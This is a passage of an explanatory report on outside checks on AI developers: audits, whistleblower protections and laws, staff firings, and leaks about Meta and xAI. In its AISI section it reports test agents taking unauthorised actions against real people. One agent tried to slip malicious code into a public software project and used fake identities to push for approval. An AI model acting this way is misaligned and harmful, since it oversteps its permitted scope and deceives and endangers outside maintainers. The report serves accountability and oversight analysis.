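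Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make it "harder for others to check METR's work", in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by arguing that revealing what was behind the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the danger. That argument is stronger for research methods than it would be for a safety failure, where the affected people have a claim to know what happened. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's choice between them.

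One remedy would be to let a second investigator see the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it supports the first investigator's conclusions. The developer would keep its secrets, and readers would no longer depend on a single organisation's judgement.

### A tester with its own records

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one of its tests on its own computers, so it didn't have to ask a developer for the transcripts when the test went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, a comparison of seven models on simulated computer networks in July 2026. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the machines. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved.

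AISI found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

Because AISI had all the records, it could also count the runs that had gone well. The 19 actions came from 10 of 122 runs. One of those 10 was among the 35 runs that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%), so the other nine must have been among the 43 that used Mythos 5 (about 21%). These rates are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere, since AISI had switched off some safety filters and had set up the task wrongly in some runs. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had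 left behind. Even so, a list of incidents alone would not have allowed this comparison.

AISI held the records, but it had a different conflict of interest because it was investigating its own mistake. It admitted that it had deliberately given the agents open internet access, had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, and had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. It also planned to have METR review the incident, which is a sensible check on AISI's own account.

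AISI's independence from developers has limits as well. It could run the test with the filters off only because the companies treated it as a trusted partner. It also had no transcripts of what the same models did inside Anthropic or OpenAI, where most of the failures in this report happened.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

There is good experimental evidence, from a very different industry, on what happens when an inspector depends on the company it inspects. Gujarat, a state in western India, requires many of its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. Under the ordinary system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

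*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 factories. At about half of the factories, chosen at random, auditors no longer competed for business. The researchers instead assigned them at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. A second team repeated the measurements at some of these factories, also chosen at random. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

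Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements put the figure at 59%, so the auditors caught at most about 12% of the violators (7 ÷ 59). Their readings clustered just below the legal limit, where few of the true readings fell.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, which makes it hard to blame the false reports on incompetence or poor equipment. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they now expected the regulator to find out about it, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

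The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the money or the repeat measurements. A government that copied only one of these changes might get a much smaller effect.

An auditor chosen and paid by an AI developer has a strong reason to be lenient. In past financial frauds, auditors who exposed a client often lost its business. METR took no fee for its work at OpenAI, but that removes only part of the problem, because METR still needs developers to give it access. Its account of the drafting shows that the investigators were aware of this.

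The Gujarat system would be harder to apply to AI. A second team can check whether a factory's emissions exceed a legal limit by repeating the measurement with the same equipment. But two competent investigators could read the same transcripts and disagree about whether a model had behaved recklessly or had misunderstood its task. Anthropic changed its mind on that question within weeks. Random assignment also requires qualified auditors who don't already work for the developer or its competitors, and there are few of them.

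In one respect, though, checking auditors' work would be easier in AI, because only a handful of companies train the largest models. Gujarat's regulator had hundreds of factories to cover, so the second team could visit only some of them. In AI, a government could have a second team check part of every audit. That team could draw its own random sample of transcripts and see whether the first auditor had missed anything serious, without repeating the whole audit. METR used random messages in a similar way to find out how much of the evidence it lacked.

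### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first American state to require regular outside audits of AI developers when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These developers will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by not inviting investigators, which addresses one of the main complaints about the OpenAI investigation.

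How much the audits reveal will depend heavily on who selects the auditor. If each developer picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old system, and a clean report will be weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Illinois could make clean reports more credible by assigning auditors from an approved list and collecting the fees itself.

Access matters just as much, because an auditor who reads only the files the company supplies could end up in the same position as METR and Redwood after their first visit, with 285 transcripts and no idea that these covered about 30% of the activity. A right to draw a random sample from the full logs would prevent this, as long as the auditor could also independently confirm that the logs were complete. METR's terms with Anthropic suggest that, at a minimum, the auditor should be able to say publicly that the company removed something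 and whether the conclusions depended on it.

A yearly audit can also miss transcripts that the developer has already deleted. If a developer deletes transcripts after six months, an auditor who arrives in December can't read any from before June. For the audit to cover the whole year, the developer would have to keep transcripts for at least 12 months, plus the time the audit takes.

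## When insiders report and what happens to them

Outside auditors have to work out where to look, but an employee who saw a failure happen can point to the right file if they are willing to speak and someone listens.

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats gave this account in an October letter to OpenAI, citing The New York Times. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out when it answered an earlier letter in August. If the account is accurate, executives already knew about the weak monitoring that let the breach go unnoticed in OpenAI's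 logs.

### From the first report to the last

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, traced what happened to 30 whistleblowers. They picked the cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they filled in 58 fields, such as whom the person told first and how the employer responded. This took between 90 minutes and three hours of research per case, mostly in interviews and news reports.

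Half of the 30 first reported the problem inside their organisation, and the rest went straight to an outsider. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. Similarly, three-quarters of the people paid by the SEC's reward programme had first tried to deal with the problem internally, according to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal by a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI.

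Employers retaliated against at least 17 (57%) of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study, and possibly as many as 20 (67%). The exact number is uncertain because the sources were sometimes incomplete. Between 20% and 30% unjustly lost their jobs, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged about half of their careers, although it helped a few. Only four (13%) sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it.

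Most of the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event. In the 19 ongoing cases with a known end date, it lasted a median of three years, but a few cases that went on for decades raised the mean to about seven. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it, so much of the delay in stopping it probably came before they knew about it or after their first report failed.

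These figures describe only whistleblowers who succeeded in drawing attention to wrongdoing, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Suppose 100 employees each report a problem to their managers. The managers quietly fix 90 of the problems. The other ten employees become known by going to the press, and six of them lose their jobs. A list of famous whistleblowers would show a retaliation rate of 60%, but the rate for everyone who reported would be 6%. Such a list can also understate retaliation, because it omits people whose employers frightened them into silence after their first report.

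The sample is also small. Even if it were unbiased, 15 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Anonymous informants seldom become famous, so 13% is almost certainly too low for whistleblowers in general.

Beri and Baker also looked for reasons that might have stopped people from reporting. At least 43% had cause to fear retaliation, at least 40% doubted that anyone would act, and at least 47% risked losing standing among the people around them. Insiders at AI companies told AIWI much the same. One expected that using the official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. In mid-2025, five of the six AI companies that AIWI examined had not published their whistleblowing policies, so neither staff nor outsiders could compare them. The sixth, OpenAI, had published its policy only after a public row over the agreements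 it made departing employees sign.

### What the named insiders revealed

Some insiders reveal facts that outsiders did not know, while others warn about dangers that many people already suspect. Such warnings can change policy, but they do not expose concealed failures.

In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India using GPT-4, before OpenAI had released the model and before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out, as the lawmakers Warren and Trahan recounted in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The incident is minor, but it fits the definition of a concealed failure better than most of the famous cases because the claim was specific, Microsoft knew whether it was true, and the company took back its denial.

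Lukasz Krupski, a Tesla technician in Norway, first raised safety concerns inside the company and later took them to regulators and the press. The internal files he passed on included thousands of customer complaints about cars that accelerated or braked unexpectedly. AIWI's summary of the case lists a recall of two million vehicles among the outcomes. But American regulators had opened their own inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, so the recall might have happened without the files.

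Frances Haugen copied a large collection of Facebook's internal research and gave it to the SEC and The Wall Street Journal in 2021. People had long argued that social media harmed some teenagers, but the documents revealed that Facebook's own researchers had found evidence of it. The tobacco documents likewise mattered mostly because they showed what the companies had known. AIWI credits Haugen with influencing the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission proposed that law in 2020, before her disclosures, so she can at most have helped to shape or speed it.

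Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that the company's AI image generator would produce violent and sexual pictures. Jones reported this internally and then, in 2024, to regulators and the public. Microsoft changed the product, and AIWI's summary lists Jones as still working there. Anyone with access to the image generator could check the claim by trying the same prompts, without relying on Jones's word or a leaked file.

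AIWI found that all six named cases had some effect on the company involved. But it counted public scrutiny as an effect, classified the outcomes itself and did not contact the companies.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, told a Senate hearing that departing staff had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or lose all their equity. The agreement also forbade them to tell anyone they had signed it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company later, as reported in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

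The secrecy clause made the agreements hard to discover. Anyone who signed could not mention them, and anyone who refused remained free to do so only at a high financial cost. Such an agreement also affects every other way information gets out of the company, because a former employee who fears losing shares may refuse to talk to a journalist or an investigator.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to The Verge, the signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, to let staff raise concerns in public and not to retaliate. The letter revealed little about any particular failure. Its claims about the risk of human extinction were well-informed opinions,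 and its complaint about the agreements drew attention to a practice that had only just become public.

Pressure on OpenAI led it to change its employee agreements, at least on paper. Anonymous whistleblowers complained about the company to the SEC, and senators asked Altman for information about the agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. By August 2024, Altman had said that OpenAI no longer forbade criticism and had removed the terms that let it cancel equity, according to a news article reposted on CapEdge.

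Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon had worked at both companies, so the opinion carries some weight. But these posts did not disclose a failure the companies had hidden, and the size of an insider's audience is a poor guide to how much new evidence the insider has brought.

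### The October 2026 dismissals

In late September 2026, OpenAI's security team called safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The security team found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with the outsider on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin identifies the outsider as Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who had investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang on October 1, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

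By their accounts, the three researchers were given different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, says the company told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or put anything in writing. He points out that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking, which he denies. Wang says she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She says she had needed access to that inbox for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove that access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The researchers also say that when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message,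 she told an executive, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

OpenAI says its investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described (full statement in The Indian Express, 2026). The company told NPR that each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside group. It denies firing them for raising safety concerns, but has not said publicly what they did.

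Outsiders can't determine from the available evidence why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. The reasons may not be the same for all three, since Wang's alleged offence differs from the other two. The researchers had been pressing OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable, and Korbak believes that was the real reason for his dismissal. But a company can have a genuine grievance against an employee whose opinions it also finds inconvenient. OpenAI had some cause to worry about its secrets. Shortly before the dismissals, the authorities arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal. Because of the disappearing messages, the chats that could show exactly what the researchers shared may no longer exist.

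The researchers say the firings have frightened their former colleagues. Their open letter describes staff as afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier, and Wang later said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These accounts come from people who are in a dispute with the company and no longer work there. The AI commentator Zvi noted at the time that several former employees had criticised the firings in public, while current ones had not commented. Fear would explain their silence, but so would ordinary caution about discussing a colleague's dismissal when nobody knows the facts.

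A better measure would be the number of concerns staff raise through OpenAI's internal channel before and after October. The company should have that number but does not publish it. Even if it did, a fall could mean either that staff were afraid to raise concerns or that fewer things had gone wrong.

Clearer rules would help whichever account is right. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has partly done this in its agreement with METR, which tells staff to share information except in certain categories, including the design of its models. Its employees can check a proposed disclosure against that list. If the researchers' account is correct, they learned what OpenAI prohibited only when it fired them for doing it.

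### Whom California protects

California's general whistleblower law forbids employers from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. SB 53 created new legal duties for AI developers, so there are more breaches to report, and it also protected some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. The table follows the interpretation in the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

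| Who reports | What they report | Protected in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A breach of the law, including SB 53 | Yes, if reported to a government agency or to someone inside with authority over the matter |
| An employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, with no breach | Yes, if reported to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside with authority over the matter |
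| Any other employee | The same danger, with no breach | No |
| A contractor | Either | Generally no |
| Any of these | Either, to a journalist or the public | Not explicitly |

The second row depends on two definitions. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, limits "covered employees" to those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Until a court decides, no one will know whether that covers only a handful of people on a safety team or also everyone who works on information security.

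A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If a person orders a model to carry out a cyberattack, the danger does not count, however large.

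Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company has to send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its board. Anonymity is likely to be weak in practice, since a company may be able to guess which of a few safety staff wrote a report, and the law does not explicitly stop it from trying to find out.

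An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to order the company to stop. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way even without the report. That rule could matter in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where the two sides disagree about the motive. The state's penalty is $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

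Whether SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns depends partly on whom they tell. The three OpenAI researchers had raised concerns about model designs inside the company, and the law might protect those conversations if the danger was serious enough. It does not list outside safety organisations as protected recipients, so an employer could lawfully object to the researchers' contact with METR and Greenblatt, even if it were forbidden to punish them for the internal conversations.

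### The charge that late amendments narrowed the law

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. An analysis by the California Legislature still referred to "employees and contractors". Amendments in early September 2025 removed contractors, and the California Legislature (2025) then described protection for employees who report "certain risks". When the San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the changes, state senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, could not recall the details, and the Senate released no direct communications with his office.

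Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the sponsors wanted a balance, partly because AI companies feared that broad protection would encourage people to reveal trade secrets or use the law unfairly against them. Critics replied that other industries seem to manage with broad protection. The newspaper compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that those laws protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard.

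Contractors are a large omission, because AI companies often hire outsiders to test whether their models are dangerous. Those testers may see a failure before any permanent employee does.

SB 53 does protect some reports made before harm occurs, although the San Francisco Public Press describes it as giving no such protection. A covered employee can report a catastrophe that has not happened yet, and any employee can report a misleading safety statement whether or not anyone has been hurt. At least one change during drafting also broadened the law. The first draft set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, and the final version halved it. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but credits it with protecting internal reports and making companies post employees'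 rights in the workplace.

### Europe, New York and Congress

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers more people than California's law. It protects contractors and shareholders, and also relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Protecting relatives could matter in AI, where couples often work for the same few companies. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for instance when there is an imminent danger or when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

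The AI Act applies this directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, opened an online channel for such reports in November 2025, so insiders can report directly to the body that enforces the rules. However, AIWI notes that retaliation still happens in the EU, and it suspects that several AI companies' internal policies break the directive.

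New York did not copy California's whistleblower clause into its own AI law, the RAISE Act. The state relies instead on an older law that protects employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". That law has no threshold of 50 deaths, and a serious danger to one person can be enough.

There is no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still a bill when AIWI discussed it that summer. It would protect people who report breaches of the law or certain serious dangers from AI. Existing federal laws protect many reports of particular offences, such as fraud against investors, but an employee who thinks a model is dangerous may have no offence to report.

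### Conduct that is dangerous but legal

Most whistleblower laws were developed to cover wrongdoing that was already defined. An accountant who finds a false invoice can point to the rule it breaks. No law sets how long AI safety tests should take, so a researcher who thinks a company has cut them too short often has no rule to point to, and may have no protection even if right about the danger.

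In 2025, before SB 53 passed, AIWI warned that an employee who reported a breach of a company's voluntary safety policy would usually have no legal protection. SB 53 closes part of this gap by requiring large frontier developers in California to publish a safety framework and follow it, so any employee can report a failure to comply. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a precise one gives staff more to report. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring would have a much stronger complaint if the company had promised a particular level of monitoring in writing.

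When no promise has been broken, the employee has to judge the size of the danger. A fault with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people would cause ten deaths on average, fewer than a fault certain to kill 40. Yet only the first could count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the second can't kill more than 50 people. A court would decide whether a 1% chance is "material", and the employee would have to predict its ruling before deciding whether to speak.

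Even when the law protects a person who reports a problem, the official who receives the report may be able to do little about it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

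The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of legal breaches rather than dangers, but the AI Act requires makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Ignoring a serious danger can therefore be a breach. How much this helps insiders will depend on how strictly the AI Office interprets those duties.

### Whether protection produces more reports

People presumably report more when they have less to lose, but this is hard to test because employers do not retaliate at random. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) addresses this problem by studying increases in American states' unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly whatever the employer's attitude to complaints. After a state raised its benefits, workers filed more complaints about unsafe workplaces with the federal safety regulator.

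This is fairly good evidence that the cost of losing a job keeps some people quiet, though its implications for AI developers are less clear. Unemployment benefits might replace a large part of a factory worker's lost wage, but they would be tiny compared with an OpenAI researcher's shares. Protecting those shares might therefore help AI whistleblowers more than protecting their salaries, and SB 53 does not mention companies taking equity back. Rewards, which seem to bring forward more informants in health care fraud, could also offset some of the loss.

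Stronger protection can also encourage false reports. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, ran a laboratory experiment in which people played managers who could break the rules, employees who could report them and prosecutors who could investigate. When the rules protected any employee who claimed to believe their own report, employees made more true reports and more false ones. Prosecutors then responded less to each report, which weakened the deterrent to misconduct. Requiring evidence before giving protection reduced the problem. The players had only small sums at stake and no careers to lose, so the experiment is better evidence of how the problem could arise than of how large it would be.

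SB 53 falls between those two versions because it requires an employee to have "reasonable cause" for a belief, which is more than holding it but less than proving it.

### False reports and dangerous secrets

Companies worry that employees with a grudge will use whistleblower laws against them. The worry has some basis, since at least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seemed to have a grudge as well as other motives. Their reports were still good enough to succeed, so a grudge does not make a report false.

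Beri and Baker's main reply is that false reports do little harm to compliance if investigators reject them. Suppose that a company which breaks a rule has a probability a of being fined, a company which obeys has a probability b, and the fine is F. Obeying the rule then saves the company, on average,

(a − b) × F.

Suppose the fine is $1 million, and a company has a 40% chance of being punished if it is guilty and a 5% chance if it is innocent. Obeying the rules then lowers its expected fine by $350,000. If false reports raise the chance of punishing the innocent to 30%, obeying lowers the expected fine by only $100,000, and some companies will decide to risk breaking the rules. The number of false reports matters only if it makes punishing the innocent more likely, or if it distracts investigators so much that they punish fewer of the guilty.

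Both are possible when an office has too few staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and critics say that only 30 to 50 people sift them, which would be about 500 to 830 tips per person. An AI office would receive far fewer, but each might take longer because somebody would have to judge whether a technical concern was sound.

The more serious objection to insider reporting is that it could disclose secrets, which can't be withdrawn the way a false accusation can. A report about a dangerous model could reveal to rivals and foreign governments how the model works, or give criminals instructions for misusing it.

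The usual way to protect sensitive details is to control where the report goes. A law can protect someone who gives those details to a regulator without protecting someone who posts them online, and SB 53 broadly does this. An employee can also describe a failure without explaining the technique behind it. In Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with outsiders.

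Employees who send secrets only to officials depend on those officials to keep them safe and understand them. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, and the Institute for Law & AI says that California's agencies still need specialised expertise to evaluate reports about AI. Until they have it, an employee with good evidence of a technical failure may have more success with a journalist, who can publish the evidence but can't offer the same legal protection.

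## What leaks to journalists have revealed

A journalist who gets a tip from inside an AI company has to check whether it is true, usually without access to the company's systems. The journalist can ask for documents, look for other people who know the same facts, and ask the company about the claims before publishing.

### What makes a leak believable

Leaked documents are usually stronger evidence than employees' recollections. Employees can misremember a meeting or know only part of what happened, and readers can't judge an anonymous source's honesty. The people who write an internal policy rarely expect a newspaper to print it. A reporter can also ask the company whether the document is genuine, and if the company confirms that it is, readers no longer have to trust the person who leaked it.

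Without a document, reporters look for more sources, but extra sources help only if they learned the facts independently. Suppose an editor thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that a source is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. One source raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Three independent sources raise them to 64 to 1, or about 98%. If all three heard the claim from the same colleague, the odds are still 4 to 1. Readers who see only "eight people familiar with the matter" can't tell whether those people learned it independently or from the same person.

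A story can also have many more sources than a particular claim within it. In February 2026 the Washington Post published *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a story about the company that developed the Grok chatbot. According to The Independent, the story drew on leaked documents and at least seven anonymous former employees of xAI or the social network X. But it cites only two people for the claim that xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

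Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment. Readers can learn little from this silence, because companies ignore accurate stories as well as inaccurate ones. A detailed reply is more useful, even if it disputes the story. In 2025 Reuters obtained documents in which Meta, the owner of Facebook, projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but would not disclose it. Readers could therefore be confident that Meta had made the estimate, though they could not tell whether it was right.

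### Sixteen anonymous cases

*Anonymous Sources*, by the advocacy group AIWI, lists 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026. AIWI selected 30 anonymous cases and judged these 16 to be related to AI safety. As with its named cases, it did not ask the companies for their side. Many of the 16 have little to do with a safety failure, as this sorting of the list shows.

| What the story did | Cases | Subjects |
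|---|---|---|
| Exposed a safety failure the company had not made public | 3 | Meta's chatbot rules; abuse material at xAI; OpenAI's shortened testing |
| Explained a failure that people could already see | 2 | Grok's sexual images; altered instructions behind Grok's offensive posts |
| Concerned business, politics or staff | 11 | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon; xAI's Pentagon contract; officials' use of Grok to monitor federal workers; delays to OpenAI's Stargate data centres; OpenAI's search for leakers, subpoenas to critics, economic research and disbanded alignment team; Sam Altman's dealings with OpenAI's board; departures of xAI's founders; Meta's troubled Llama 4 model |

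Two of the eleven are borderline. The story about Altman mentioned Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, which a former employee had already made public. The Llama 4 story included a claim that Meta had submitted a specially tuned version of the model for public benchmarks. That would mislead customers about the model's abilities, though not obviously about its safety.

The list is also a poor sample of what AI companies' own staff leak. The story about xAI's contract came from a former Pentagon official, and the one about OpenAI's subpoenas came largely from named non-profit leaders. None of the 16 cases concerns Google. Its staff may leak less, or AIWI may have looked elsewhere, but neither would mean Google has fewer failures.

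AIWI also lists what each story led to, but often the event listed came after the story and not necessarily because of it. For example, it notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after the Post's story on Grok, but by then the problem had been public for over a month. In late December 2025, X users had discovered that they could tag Grok in a post and have it digitally undress the person in a photograph. Researchers did not need an insider to measure the problem. Gold (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, reports that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images from the week to January 1 and found that 53% of those depicting people showed them in minimal clothing such as underwear or bikinis.

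The insiders helped explain why it happened. In January, Gold cited one anonymous source who said Musk had resisted limits on Grok. A month later, the Post cited several former employees and internal documents, and included an account of safety staff repeatedly warning managers. Evidence of ignored warnings could matter in lawsuits such as those Oregon and Virginia filed in November 2026, which accuse Grok's operators of misleading consumers about its safeguards. The company replied that abusers had worked aggressively to get around those safeguards and that it had acted promptly to tighten them, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026).

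### Meta's chatbot rules

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide what its chatbots could say. It allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual", and one of its examples of an acceptable reply praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. But it forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. The Pulitzer Prizes reproduces the story in *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, as part of Reuters' prize-winning coverage of Meta.

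Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages on children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that the company removed them after Reuters asked about them. Stone also admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta would not release the revised document, and it kept rules allowing chatbots to engage in romantic role play with adults and give users false information.

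Other journalists had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, but no number of test conversations could tell an outsider whether the chatbots were breaking Meta's rules or following them. The leaked document showed that the rules allowed the flirting. It also made Meta's explanation harder to accept, because several departments had approved what the company now called an error. Only Meta's logs could show how many children had had such conversations.

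Reuters paired the document with chat transcripts from the family of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment who died in March 2025 after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. The transcripts showed that the chatbot had told him it was a real woman and given him an address. The document showed that Meta's standards did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be human or proposing to meet users.

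The link between the leak and the removed passages is unusually clear, because Meta said it acted after Reuters' questions. Those questions were enough to prompt the change, which Meta made before the story appeared, although Senator Markey complained that Meta did not revise the rules until Reuters made them public. According to AIWI, 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission began inquiries.

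Officials also learned from the leak what else to ask for. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), Senator Hawley demanded Meta's risk reviews, incident logs and any material on these risks prepared for senior leaders. Unlike the standards alone, those records could show who knew about the rules and whether anyone had objected.

Later leaks from Meta revealed that it had interfered with one of the ways outsiders check on it. Meta runs a public library of the ads on its platforms, and Japanese regulators were searching it for scams. Staff worked out which searches people in Japan used to find scam ads, ran them repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. According to internal documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta replied that this was not misleading, because it had also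 removed the ads from its platforms.

Each deletion removed a real scam, but the search results stopped being a fair sample of the ads that remained, and a regulator could not have discovered this by doing more searches. An AI developer could similarly find out which questions outsiders use to test its models and fix only those answers.

### Abuse material and missing reports at xAI

In September 2025, Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* (2025) reported that some xAI workers said they had encountered AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*, the reporter interviewed more than 30 current and former workers, 12 of whom said they had dealt with sexually explicit material, including requests for abuse images. AIWI attributes the account of such requests to all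 the workers interviewed, which overstates the evidence.

The most damaging figure came from outside the company. American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they know about to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Tangermann writes in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* that NCMEC said xAI had filed no reports for 2024, a year in which the center received 67,000 reports involving generative AI. NCMEC could tell from its own records whether xAI had reported anything, which a worker reviewing Grok's conversations might not know.

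Together, the two pieces of evidence suggested a serious failure, but they did not prove that xAI had broken the law, because a company that found no such material in 2024 would also have filed no reports. To prove a breach, an investigator would need to know what xAI's staff had seen that year and whom they had told.

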